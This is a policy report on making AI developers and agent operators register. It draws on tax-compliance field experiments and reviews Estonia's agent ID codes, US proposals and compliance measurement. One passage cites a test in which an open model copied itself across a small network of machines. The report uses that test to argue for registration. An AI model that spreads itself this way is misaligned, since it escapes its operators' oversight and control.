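*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combined the results of 53 papers on randomised trials of tax messages. Among papers that reported compliance without a letter, the average rate was about 25 percent. A plain reminder added 2.7 percentage points. A reminder that appealed to duty, fairness or other people's behaviour added 1.4 points more than a plain reminder, and no type of appeal stood out from the others. A reminder that mentioned audits or fines added 3.2 points more than a plain reminder, raising compliance from 25 to about 31 percent.

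If these averages held for an AI register, about 250 of 1,000 unregistered providers would register without a letter. A reminder would bring in 27 more, a reminder with an appeal 41 more, and a reminder with a threat 59 more.

The true effects are probably smaller. Antinyan and Asatryan found that the least precise estimates tended to be more positive and that suspiciously many results were only just statistically significant. Both patterns suggest that researchers selectively reported favourable findings. Giving precise estimates more weight reduces the three effects to 1.7, 1.0 and 2.4 points. Effects measured more than two months after the letter were also about 1.4 points smaller than earlier ones, though the difference is only weakly significant.

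Most of the trials measured whether people paid. Only 12 papers measured whether people filed, which is closer to registering. The estimates for filing are of similar size, but each is too uncertain to rule out an effect of zero.

More than half of the estimates come from people who had already missed a payment deadline, and messages worked better on them than on taxpayers in general. Late payers have usually told the tax office what they owe, so they know about the debt. Many would eventually pay without a message, so part of the effect is that the money arrives sooner. A letter to an AI provider that has never heard of the registration duty would tell it about the duty as well as prompt it to register, which could make the effect much larger. But the provider can also decide that the duty doesn't apply to it, which someone with an agreed tax debt can't do.

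The gain from a letter also depends on the starting compliance rate. Raising compliance from 25 to 27.7 percent means persuading 3.6 percent of the people who weren't complying. If a letter persuaded the same share of non-compliers when a register already had 80 percent of the firms that should be on it, coverage would rise by only 0.7 percentage points.

Reminders don't work only by countering forgetfulness. In a laboratory game in *Nudging tax compliance* (Di Bartolomeo, Fedeli and Papa, 2026), 192 participants repeatedly decided how much income to declare. In some rounds, half of them received a message that contained no new information, and everyone knew that the chance of an audit was 50 percent with or without it. The message still cut the chance of evading by about 16 percentage points, although nobody could have forgotten a decision they were making at that moment. Being contacted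 at all may remind people that they are supposed to comply. The size of the effect won't carry over to firms, because the participants played 32 rounds in an afternoon for small sums, and firms decide under very different conditions.

### The British reminder letters

The best-known success for norm messages comes from the UK. *The Behavioralist As Tax Collector* (Hallsworth, List and colleagues, 2017) reports two trials run with the tax authority in 2011 and 2012. They covered more than 200,000 people who had declared their income but not paid the tax on time. Everyone got a reminder letter, most with an extra sentence or two, and the researchers checked after 23 days who had paid.

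| Addition to the reminder | Extra people paying, 2011 (points) | Extra people paying, 2012 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten people pay on time | 1.3 | – |
| Nine in ten people in the UK pay on time | 2.1 | – |
| The same, plus "you are in the very small minority" who haven't | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| The minority sentence alone | – | 4.7 |
| Tax pays for health care, roads and schools | 1.6 | – |
| Nine in ten people agree that everyone should pay on time | – | 1.7 |
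| We are charging you interest | – | 3.9 |
| How to pay, and whom to call if you disagree | – | 3.2 |

The reminder itself raised compliance by about seven percentage points in the first trial, so adding the minority sentence had most of the effect of sending a second letter. The sentence cost almost nothing to add, and in 2011 its effect was still detectable after 70 days.

Messages about what other people do worked better than messages about what other people approve of, by about 1.4 points on average. The other results are hard to turn into rules for writing letters. "88% of people agree" worked twice as well as "nine out of ten people agree", although the two mean nearly the same thing. The dry notice about interest did almost as well as the best norm message.

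The minority sentence may also have worked partly as a threat. In a follow-up laboratory test, readers found it more threatening than the plain message about the UK, though they didn't rate detection or punishment as more likely. *What motivates people to pay their taxes?*, a later set of trials by an overlapping team (Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues), found that messages about the tax collector's monitoring and enforcement were the main driver of compliance.

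A trial in Austria tested a duty much more like registration, and its results were less encouraging about norms. Gerlinde Fellner, Rupert Sausgruber and Christian Traxler varied the letters sent to households suspected of having a television without a licence. According to Hallsworth and colleagues, receiving a letter had about the same effect as in Britain, but messages about morality and about other people's behaviour had no significant effect overall. In areas with a lot of evasion, information about others seemed to help and the moral messages seemed to do harm. The appeals in Belgium also failed.

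Norm messages also have to be true, which is a problem for an AI registry. The British authority could truthfully write that nine people in ten pay on time, but a registry that doesn't know how many firms should have registered can't calculate a compliance rate. If only 30 percent have registered, publishing that figure would show unregistered firms that they are in the majority. New York's office might be able to write to one missing lab in January 2027 that every other large frontier developer has filed, which would be a very strong form of the minority message. For ordinary providers, statements about how to comply and the consequences of delay are safer because they are true whatever the compliance rate.

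Appeals to the public good also need a concrete benefit to describe. In the payroll tax trial by Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024), small firms responded significantly to appeals that described what taxes pay for, though less than to a likely audit. A new register has no benefits to describe yet, but its office could use this kind of appeal once it has an example, such as a security flaw that it reported quickly to every provider on its list.

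### Do penalties drive out goodwill?

A common objection to fines is that they lead people to treat a duty as something they can pay to avoid. In the classic example, published by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in 2000, several Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they felt they were now paying for the extra time, and they went on coming late after the centres dropped the fine. If developers register mostly out of civic feeling, a daily fine might likewise make them less likely to register.

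The cleanest test of voluntary tax payment comes from a German church tax. Protestants in part of Bavaria owe their local church between €5 and €100 a year, depending on income. The church has the legal right to check payments against income tax records but had never used it, so people who paid did so voluntarily. In *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) compared what each person paid with what they owed. About 20 percent paid the full amount or more. The other 80 percent paid too little, and most of them paid nothing.

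A threat could damage the goodwill of that 20 percent. The researchers randomly varied the tax notices of more than 35,000 people, and some notices announced a chance of an audit. Evaders who received these notices paid more, and payments from people who had been paying in full didn't change significantly. The most effective threat was a 50 percent chance of an audit for anyone who paid €10 or less, with no audit for anyone who paid more. Naming the average payment and praising the parish's good works had little effect on anyone.

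Some notices offered a small chance of a cash prize, a mention in the local newspaper, or both. J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany* reports that people who already gave more than they owed gave still more, while evaders became slightly more likely to evade. The researchers' explanation is that a reward makes a compulsory payment look voluntary. An AI registry that gives firms a "responsible developer" badge for filing could likewise make filing look optional.

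Some evidence supports the objection. Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke (2016) found in another German field experiment that telling people about the legal norm reduced intrinsic motivation among those who had little of it, while strongly motivated people didn't respond. So crowding out happens, but seemingly among people who were already contributing little.

Crowding out would have to be large to outweigh the gain from a threat. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 providers would register from a sense of duty and the other 800 would not. A credible threat that moved 5 percent of the 800 would bring in 40 providers. It would have to deter a fifth of the willing 200 to cancel that gain. The church experiment found no crowding out close to that size.

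The day-care result is more relevant to the size of a fine than to whether there should be one. Collecting a child late had been discourteous but free, and the fine put a low price on it. A company with billions in revenue might likewise treat New York's fine of $1,000 a day as a small fee for not disclosing its shareholders. The office should therefore describe the fine as a penalty for breaking the ban on operating without a current statement, and never as the cost of filing late.

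### Publishing the names of people who owe

In 2012 Slovenia announced that it would publish the names of businesses and self-employed people with large overdue tax debts, and the first list came out four months later. *Shaming for Tax Enforcement* (Dwenger and Treber, 2022) uses this gap to separate the effect of the threat of being named from the effect of being named. Companies cut their tax debts significantly before the list appeared, especially in industries where reputation matters. The self-employed responded less. An early summary by Dwenger puts the fall at 8.5 percent. Publication reduced debts slightly further among those named, but this extra effect soon faded. Businesses that had been paying properly continued to do so, which is further evidence against the crowding-out objection.

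Publicity worked less evenly on individuals in the United States. Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano wrote to 34,334 people in three states who owed tax, and varied how strongly the letters emphasised that others could see the debt. Stronger emphasis made people with debts under $2,500 more likely to pay, but had no significant effect on those who owed more. Reminders of the financial penalties worked regardless of the size of the debt, and information about neighbours' debts had no effect. Someone with a large debt may be unable to pay it, so the result doesn't show that people with a lot at stake feel no shame. Registration costs almost everybody little, so it is more like the small debts.

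Both policies published the names of people the tax office knew to be in breach. New York will instead publish the names of developers that have filed, so readers can spot a missing developer only if they already know it should be on the list.

Reporters could easily use the list to find large frontier developers that failed to file. Suppose they follow 12 labs, ten of which have to file, and nine of those ten do. Three labs would be missing from the list, one of them unlawfully, and a reporter could call all three in an afternoon.

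The EU database reveals much less about ordinary providers. If 60 percent of the EU's roughly 7,425 high-risk developers registered, 69,795 of its estimated 74,250 AI developers would be missing from the database, but only 2,970 of those, about 4 percent, would be breaking the law. A developer's absence would therefore be too weak a sign of a breach to justify embarrassing them. A public list of agent operators would not show who had failed to register, because almost anyone could be running an agent. Publishing it would also expose private people without improving compliance.

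To shame ordinary providers, a registry would have to name confirmed offenders, as Slovenia did. The Slovenian results suggest announcing the list well in advance, since the threat of being named produced most of the effect. The registry should write to each firm before naming it and give it time to object, because some of these firms will have a valid exemption. A small provider named by mistake could lose customers before the correction appears.

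### How AI companies behave when only reputation is at stake

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight public commitments to the White House, with no legal penalty for breaking them. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how much compliance they had shown publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

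The ranking fits the idea that reputation matters most to firms in the public eye. It could also reflect the scoring method, since the scores depend on what outsiders can see and large AI labs publish more about their models. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, which may mean that they did little or that they did not disclose what they did. The commitments were also often vaguely worded, and nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance.

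*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure more directly. Each edition scores the companies behind general-purpose models on 100 items. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall comes from changes to the questions. But among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025.

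The index also relies on companies to fill in a report, which makes it a small voluntary register. All nine companies that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions prepared their own reports in 2024. In 2025 seven did, and the researchers wrote the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Nine companies are too few to show a trend, but the drop is discouraging for anyone who hopes that voluntary disclosure will grow by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's members ranked in the middle in 2025. The researchers suggest that these firms want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

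Registering requires much less than either exercise, so frontier developers will probably file to avoid being the one missing from the list. Reputation has much less effect on the parts of a filing that the public doesn't see, such as the shareholder list. New York's office could extend the pressure a little by printing the date of the last update beside each developer's name. People would then have reason to question a statement that hasn't changed since before a widely reported funding round.

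### Why the first months matter

Norms can also discourage people from registering. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government replaced local property taxes in England and Wales with a poll tax, which charged nearly every adult in an area the same amount. Many people thought it unfair, and protesters organised under the slogan "Don't Register, Don't Pay, Don't Collect". The government abolished the tax in 1993 and went back to taxing property.

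*Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion* (Besley, Jensen and Persson, 2023) follows 346 local councils from 1980 to 2009. Councils failed to collect just under 3 percent of the tax people owed before the poll tax, and between 10 and 15 percent during it. The share was still 6.3 percent in the first two years of the new property tax, and councils with the most poll tax evasion continued to have more evasion than others for up to ten years. The poll tax led to a total loss of roughly £4 billion to £5.5 billion in 2009 prices, about half of it after the government had abolished the tax.

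In Besley and colleagues' model, people care what others think of them, and they judge how shameful evasion is by how common it was the year before. While evaders are a minority, each additional one makes evading less shameful for everybody else. If λ̂ is the normal evasion rate, β the sudden rise and α a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly last year's evasion affects this year's, then evasion t years after the shock is

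λ_t = λ̂ + βα^t

If the normal evasion rate is 3 percent, an unpopular tax raises it by 10 points and α is 0.7 (an illustrative value), evasion would be 13 percent at its peak, 6.4 percent three years later and 4.7 percent after five. If nobody cared what others did, α would be zero and evasion would return to 3 percent as soon as the tax ended.

Weak collection is the main rival explanation, and the researchers tested it in several ways. Councils with high and low poll tax evasion took similar proportions of late payers to court afterwards, and they collected business taxes equally well. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the norm explanation plausible but does not prove it.

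The effect should be weaker for an AI register than it was for the poll tax. The poll tax cost people money, its opponents organised, and neighbours talked about it. AI providers mostly can't see whether their competitors have registered, and a firm that misses the deadline through ignorance isn't protesting. On the other hand, Britain had centuries of local taxation before the poll tax, and compliance eventually recovered towards its old level. A new register has no old level to return to, so providers could come to regard the first published figures as normal.

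The EU is running this risk now. If the duty to register has applied since August 2026, providers may already be learning that a deadline can pass without consequences. Formally postponing the duty would do less harm than leaving its status in doubt, because providers can't break a rule that isn't yet in force. Once the duty applies, the Commission should avoid announcing only the number of registrations. If it announced that 400 systems had registered, other firms would conclude, correctly or not, that hardly anyone complies. It would be better to start with a group that the authorities can list in full, such as suppliers to public bodies, get nearly all of them registered, and publish that percentage first.

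## Registering AI agents

Regulators need a name and an address to use audits, reminder letters, amnesties or published lists. A company that trains a large model has both, and its training run takes months and leaves a record in its cloud bills. An AI agent can start, do its work and disappear within an afternoon, and its operator may never have filed anything with the state except a tax return. A legislature has to decide what goes on the register before it can set a fine or design a form for agents.

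### Why agents are hard to count

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, uses an invented household in 2030 to illustrate how hard it can be to tell how many AI agents acted on one human decision. An assistant on someone's phone offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and they tap "Yes". The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends a group of small open models to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's access point. By then the small agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that approved the connection.

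Copying alone would make a list of agents unreliable, since an operator can turn one agent into a hundred in seconds. The owner can also replace an agent's underlying model and keep its memory, instructions and accounts. A register that identified agents by their model would need a new entry after every upgrade, and one that ignored the model wouldn't record a change that could greatly alter the agent's behaviour. Agents also start other agents without asking, so even a conscientious owner couldn't write a full list.

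Companies have a similar problem with their own staff. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that people in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. A company can't register an agent it doesn't know about, whatever the fine for not registering or the benefit of doing so.

### What goes on the register

A register could list each running copy, each agent product, each operator, or each legal entity set up to own agents. A small firm, for example, might run 1,000 short-lived copies of two commercial products.

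| Unit | Who files | Entries for this firm | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | The firm | 1,000 | Anything that changes after filing |
| Agent product | The companies that sell the products | None (the sellers file two) | Whose agent did something |
| Operator | The firm | 1 | Which copy did something |
| Legal entity that owns agents | Whoever sets up the entity | 1 or more | The human owner, unless the law demands a name |

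If the form takes ten minutes, registering every copy takes

1,000 × 10 minutes = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours

Registering the operator takes ten minutes. At $30 an hour, the firm would spend $5,000 on the copies and $5 on itself.

Software could file the forms, so the hours aren't a decisive argument against registering copies, but the register would still be a poor guide to which copies are running. If 100,000 operators each start 50 agents a day, the office receives 5 million entries a day and 1.8 billion a year. If each agent runs for 20 minutes, only about 69,000 are running at any moment, so after a year roughly one entry in 26,000 is for an agent that is still running. The old entries could help an investigator find out who ran a particular copy last March, but a bank or shop can keep that record itself, as long as each agent shows its operator's code when it acts.

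Registering products makes sense for questions about design, such as whether an agent resists hijacking. A few hundred companies could be responsible for products that millions of people use. But product registration doesn't help a shop find out who sent the agent that placed a fraudulent order.

### One number for many transactions

Tax authorities settled a similar question long ago by registering businesses rather than individual sales. A shop that makes 100,000 sales a year registers for VAT once and puts its VAT number on its invoices, so an inspector can trace any invoice to the shop. For wages, tax authorities leave the reporting to employers.

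The equivalent system for agents would give each operator one code, which all of its agents would show when they act, and commercial agent services would do the filing. A company that already has a customer's name and payment details could register the customer at sign-up and ask only for confirmation. A few large services could register most of their users this way, including people who would never have filled out a government form.

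Some countries also have a model for the rights that go with the code. *Built for Delegation* (2026), by the digital government specialist Luukas Ilves, explains that in Estonia an accountant files a company's tax return under her own identity, using rights the company has granted her. The tax portal therefore records that she isn't the owner, what she may do, and when her authority ends. The tax and customs authority alone offers at least 191 separate permissions. If the owner gives an AI agent the same work and a login, the agent's actions appear in the portal as the owner's.

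### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed an advisory council's proposal to make Estonia the first country with a personal identification code for AI agents, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The Estonian Government's announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, covered agents acting for people and for companies. An owner could limit an agent to viewing data, for instance, or to spending up to a set amount.

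In August, Ilves gave a personal view of this idea that was more modest than the legal rights for machines reported in some headlines. A person would get another code in the same format as the Estonian personal code but from a visibly different series, probably starting with 9. A separate register would link it to the owner. The code would cover whatever software the owner uses, so the owner could change agents every day without filing anything. This avoids the counting problem because the state never needs to know how many agents there are.

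Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the original plan let individuals and companies register several agents each. By October, the plan allowed only individuals to register, with one agent each, and the government will assess the results before going further. How much the limit matters depends on what "one agent" means. If the code works as Ilves describes, someone with a dozen agents can use it for all of them. If it belongs to one program, the other eleven stay unregistered. Leaving out companies is a loss in either case, since they are used to filing forms and probably run many of the agents that move money.

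Officials allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft, according to the business newspaper Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, called the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous in 11 pages of comments, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry approved it by the deadline, and the only government body that did was the State Chancellery.

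Cybernetica's main technical objection is that a personal code doesn't prove who is presenting it. Estonian personal codes aren't secret and appear on invoices, so a bank needs other evidence that the program presenting a code acts for its owner. Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, told Estonia's public broadcaster that agents would need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to the national ID card. If an owner gives an agent broad authority over a bank account and the agent's key is stored on a laptop, malware could copy the key. The thief could then use the account without the owner's ID card, so giving the agent a code would have made the account easier to rob.

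The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, said the codes wouldn't give agents identities of their own and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her statement addresses the concern about legal rights but not the concern about stolen keys.

The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, as Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI*, and it goes next to the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament. It would amend the Public Information Act to allow people to register a code, but would not require them to. Because registration would be optional, the code will spread only as far as banks and government portals make it useful.

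### Senator Warner's draft

In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of a bill called the AI AGENT Act. The bill would create a federal registry of trusted agents and make agents act somewhat like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The draft has no legal force and could change a lot before it becomes law, if it ever does.

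A duty of loyalty makes most sense for the company that builds and sells an agent, which suggests that Warner's registry would list products or services, not their users. The bill's full name also mentions "access" and "gatekeeper exchange". If big platforms had to admit the agents on the list, companies would have a strong commercial reason to join, and compliance would probably be high. Even then, a shop would not learn which user an agent was acting for.

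Estonia's approach would be hard to copy in the United States. Every Estonian resident already has a personal code that banks, schools and pharmacies use, so an agent's code can be linked to a person's. The United States has no federal law on digital identity. Vietnam's situation is closer to Estonia's. A draft law submitted to its National Assembly in October 2026 would extend electronic identity to software and link each program to its owner, according to Blycha and colleagues.

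### Companies that agents run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that humans would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The law would treat anything an agent did with the entity's credentials as the entity's own act, however many copies of the agent took part.

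The check would use digital signatures. The registry stores a public key for each A-corp, which anyone can use to confirm that a signature was made with the matching private key. The agent in charge holds the private key and issues limited permissions to other agents, for example to spend up to $100. An agent placing an order signs it, and the shop checks the signature and the limit against the registry. According to the article, this should take a fraction of a second. Web browsers already confirm the identity of websites in much the same way, billions of times a day. If the order is fraudulent, an investigator can trace the permission back to the A-corp and then to its owner.

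The article predicts that some businesses will ask for these credentials even if no law requires it, because they want to know whom to sue. It gives four reasons why this won't be enough. Someone hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, so they had no chance to ask for credentials. Some agents will present false credentials. Some businesses, such as sellers of illegal goods, prefer anonymous customers. Others would rather not ask, because they are harder to blame for what they don't know.

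Arbel and colleagues therefore want to require agents that take economically significant actions to belong to a registered A-corp, and to require businesses to check the agents' credentials, as banks must check who their customers are. A business that didn't check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. Purchases that people make themselves would need no new checks.

This puts the legal duty on a business with a fixed address and something to lose, which is where it works best according to the tax evidence. The choice of what to register is more doubtful. Setting up a company is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with email, and many Sri Lankan shopkeepers wouldn't register even when offered cash. An agent service could create the entity automatically, but then millions of people would own companies without knowing it.

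The link to a human owner would also need stricter rules than ordinary company law. The article suggests extending the registries that American states already keep, but its notes show that those registries collect little information. Delaware's certificate for a limited liability company must list the address of the registered office and the name and address of an agent who accepts legal papers. The federal government exempts companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. An A-corp register built on the same rules would often give an investigator a mailing address but not the owner's name.

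Limited liability is the main attraction of an A-corp for owners, but also its main drawback for everyone else. If an A-corp holds $2,000 and its agents cause $50,000 of damage, the victim may recover only $2,000 unless a court makes the owner pay the rest. Arbel and colleagues accept this partly because it encourages people to register, and say that the law could make owners pay more if experience showed the need. Kevin Werbach proposes addressing the problem with tiers of registration, according to a summary by Blycha and colleagues. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier, a middle tier adds legal protection for the operator, and the top tier also requires a bond that can compensate victims. This would fit the tax evidence fairly well, since basic registration requires very little and operators benefit from the legal protection in the higher tiers.

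The article also makes the bolder claim that A-corps would make agents themselves respond to fines. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, so those in charge of an A-corp would avoid lawsuits and share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that did this badly would go broke. This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, but a register would be useful even if agents never responded to fines, because it would help trace their actions to a person.

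### Where operators would register

Fines give operators little reason to register, since the operator in the earlier example expected to lose only 50 cents. Losing access to services is a much stronger incentive. Suppose an agent saves its owner an hour a month on bills, worth $30, and the bank accepts only agents that have a registration code. The code is worth $360 a year to the owner, over 700 times the expected fine, and takes ten minutes to get. Compliance should therefore depend mostly on how much an agent relies on services that require a code.

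| What the agent does | Who could check | Likely compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Files tax returns, reads health records | The government portal | Nearly complete, if the portal turns away agents without a code |
| Pays bills from a bank account | The bank | High |
| Buys from online shops with the owner's card | The shop or card company | Middling |
| Works on a company's internal files | The company itself | Depends on whether managers know about it |
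| Runs an open model at home and only reads public websites | Nobody | Low |

Agent operators will probably get a code for the services that demand one and ignore registration elsewhere. Firms in Belo Horizonte did much the same, getting the one licence that inspectors asked to see and mostly ignoring the other registrations. This is a guess from the tax evidence, as no country has yet tried checking agents for codes.

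The shops are in the middle because an agent can pretend to be its owner. A check catches a false code, but it can't catch an agent that shows no code and fills in the checkout page like any other customer. The $360 benefit disappears if the owner can get the same service by giving the agent a password. Estonian banks and portals are better protected than most because their customers log in with an ID card or a phone app and enter a PIN. Owners could hand all of that to an agent, but it is risky and many would hesitate. A shop that accepts a saved card number doesn't have this protection.

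Services can give owners a reason to register their agents honestly by limiting the damage registered agents can do. Suppose an owner has €5,000 in an account and there is a 1 percent chance each year that a hijacked agent empties it. The expected loss is €50 a year. If the registration code lets the bank cap the agent's spending at €200, the expected loss falls to €2, so the cap is worth €48 a year to the owner. The cap only works if the bank enforces it, because a hijacked agent stops policing its own limits. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system* describes an Estonian working group that also concluded that limits belong in the systems that receive an agent's actions.

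### Privacy

If an agent shows the same code everywhere, a pharmacy, a bookshop and a dating site can combine their records without knowing the owner's name. One leak that connects the code to a person then exposes all of those records. The exposure cost, X, is probably higher here for a private person than for a company that lists its office address.

Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to a credit card. The merchant learns that the card is valid, but only the bank knows who owns it, unless a court orders the bank to disclose the owner. Blycha and colleagues similarly want a register that needn't show names to the people who consult it. Neither scheme by itself stops businesses from comparing records to track an agent by its permanent number. A better design would have the agent show a different number to each business, and only the registry could link those numbers.

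If every check passes through the registry, it will hold a record of where everyone's agents go. Mobile driving licences avoid this, because the person checking one can confirm that it is genuine without contacting the issuer. Agents could carry credentials of the same kind, though according to Blycha and colleagues no national identity system yet provides them. These credentials would be slower to cancel. If a stolen credential lasts 24 hours, a shop that doesn't contact the registry may go on accepting it until the next day. That risk seems acceptable for a grocery order, but a bank should probably check with the registry before a large transfer.

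### A target for attackers

A single register of agents would attract criminals and foreign intelligence services. If it stores only public keys, a thief who copies it can't use them to sign anything, but could still use the list of who runs agents to choose victims. An attacker who can edit entries could replace a company's key with their own and then act in its name, so the registry needs tight control over edits and a permanent record of each one.

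Outages are a more ordinary danger. A registry that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and during those hours every business that depends on live checks must either refuse all agents or admit them unchecked. Credentials that work offline help with this too.

The Estonian experts worry mostly about the millions of laptops and phones that would hold the agents' keys. The state can guard one database well, but it can't guard all those devices, so it can only limit what a stolen key can be used for. At first, new codes should only let agents view and prepare documents, and the owner should confirm payments with an ID card until agents' keys are as hard to steal as the card. These limits answer Ansper's objection more directly than anything the minister has said, though they would make agents less convenient at first.

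### Honest users pay and bad actors stay out

Criminals won't register their agents voluntarily. If a million honest people each spend ten minutes on the form, they lose time worth $5 million at $30 an hour, while fraudsters who don't register lose none. Pre-filling the form with details that an agent service already has could cut this time by nine tenths, but the burden would still fall only on honest people.

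The objection that people with something to hide won't register is only partly right, because honest people's agents also cause harm. The household in *How to Count AIs* wanted faster internet and had no idea its agents would get into a defence contractor's network. Tracing such accidents is a large part of a register's purpose, and the people involved have no reason to avoid registering beforehand.

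A register also gives businesses a reason to distrust unknown agents. Blycha and colleagues, whose firm develops software for such a registry, apply this to agents that copy themselves from machine to machine and have no owner. They cite a simplified test by Anthropic's researchers, with the break-in step made trivial, in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a small network in four of five trials. Registration wouldn't prevent such an agent from taking over a computer, but it could keep the agent from buying computing power, selling its work or opening an account if the businesses it approached checked for a code.

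That protection grows with the number of businesses that check, and Blycha and colleagues conclude that registration should begin before unregistered agents become widespread. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Britain's experience with the poll tax also suggests that early habits last. Determined criminals will still get in, most simply by paying to use someone else's code. Owners would have less reason to rent out their codes if they were held responsible for whatever was done with them.

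The proposals barely address the problem of wrongful refusals. If businesses make 10 million checks a day and wrongly refuse half a percent, they block 50,000 lawful purchases or payments daily, nearly all by honest users. This is a good reason to begin with the lighter version that Arbel and colleagues mention, which would cover only high-risk areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. An agent would need a code to move money or request medical records, but not to reorder groceries. Banks and hospitals already have to check who is making such requests.

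## How to measure compliance

Suppose the European Commission announces in 2028 that 4,000 companies have registered a high-risk AI system. The Commission roughly estimates that 7,425 companies with ten or more employees have such a system, which would put the compliance rate at 54 percent. If the real number is 20,000, the rate would be 20 percent. The register can't show which rate is right, because it lists only the companies that registered.

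The compliance rate is the number of developers that have properly registered divided by the number that should have. An office can easily count the entries in its register, but it has to look elsewhere to find how many developers should have registered. China's regulator, for example, publishes how many AI services it has accepted but not how many should have filed. Auditors, academics and campaigners have tried several ways to estimate the missing number, and each tends to err in a direction that a careful office can predict.

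### Random audits and the tax gap

Tax authorities measure compliance in money. HMRC, the British tax authority, defines the tax gap in *Measuring tax gaps 2026 edition* (2026) as the difference between the tax that people should in theory pay and the tax they do pay. The IRS's latest estimate puts the US gap at $696 billion for 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap* defines its three parts. Underreporters file a return that understates what they owe, underpayers file correctly but don't pay on time, and non-filers don't send a return. Non-filers account for $63 billion, or 9 percent of the gap.

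The IRS estimates underreporting by closely auditing a random sample of returns. It scales up the errors it finds to the whole population and adds an allowance for income that even careful auditors miss. The sample has to be random because ordinary audits target people who already look suspicious, so their error rate is far too high to apply to everyone else. The Danish audit experiment avoided this problem by also choosing taxpayers at random.

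A random sample of tax returns leaves out people who didn't file one. To find non-filers, the IRS looks for people who filed nothing even though employers, banks or clients reported paying them, and works out what they would owe. For some earlier estimates, researchers instead matched Census Bureau survey answers with tax records to find households that earned enough to have to file but didn't. Both methods probably miss people who live on cash and tell no one about it, so the estimate of non-filing is likely to be too low.

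Tax gap estimates are also less precise than they look. HMRC estimates the gap for 2024–25 at £59.2 billion, or 6.4 percent of all tax due, according to *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026) from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute. HMRC first put the previous year's gap at 5.3 percent but has since revised it to 6 percent. That 0.7-point revision is larger than the 0.4-point rise between the two years. Comparing the new figure with the unrevised one would have shown a rise of 1.1 points.

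Enforcement totals can't replace an estimate of the compliance gap. HMRC's *Tax gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) reports that the authority collected and protected a record £48 billion through its compliance work in a year when the tax gap grew. Inspectors can bring in more money because they work better or because there is more evasion to find. Similarly, an AI office couldn't tell from the number of warning letters it sent whether compliance had improved.

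To measure non-registration with random audits, an AI office would have to sample from all companies, not from its own register. The Commission's figures imply that about one in 222 of the EU's roughly 1.65 million companies with ten or more employees has a high-risk system. Finding 100 of these at random would mean contacting about 22,000 companies. If 60 of the 100 had registered, the estimated compliance rate would be 60 percent, give or take about ten points. A five-minute questionnaire would take the companies about 1,800 hours in total, which is manageable, but many would ignore it.

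The office could cut the cost by concentrating on industries likely to have high-risk systems. If one software company in 20 has one (an assumed figure), a sample of 2,000 software companies would yield the same 100. The office would still need a smaller sample from other industries, since a bank, for example, may have built its own credit-scoring system. Neither sample would include companies with fewer than ten employees or providers based outside the EU. Some companies won't know that the rule covers them and will answer wrongly, so the office would have to ask what a product does and classify it itself.

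### Matching the register against other lists

A cheaper method is to compare the register with someone else's list. The best recent example concerns data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information about people who aren't their customers. California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont require them to register, and California fines unregistered brokers $200 a day.

In April 2025 Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, copied the four states' registers and an older Californian one. They matched companies by business name, email address and web domain, then checked the list of missing companies by hand. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025), a letter to the Californian authorities, counts 750 brokers that had registered in at least one of the states at some time.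 Of these, 291 were missing from California's current register. The EFF reports that 309 were missing from Vermont's register, 475 from Oregon's and 524 from Texas's.

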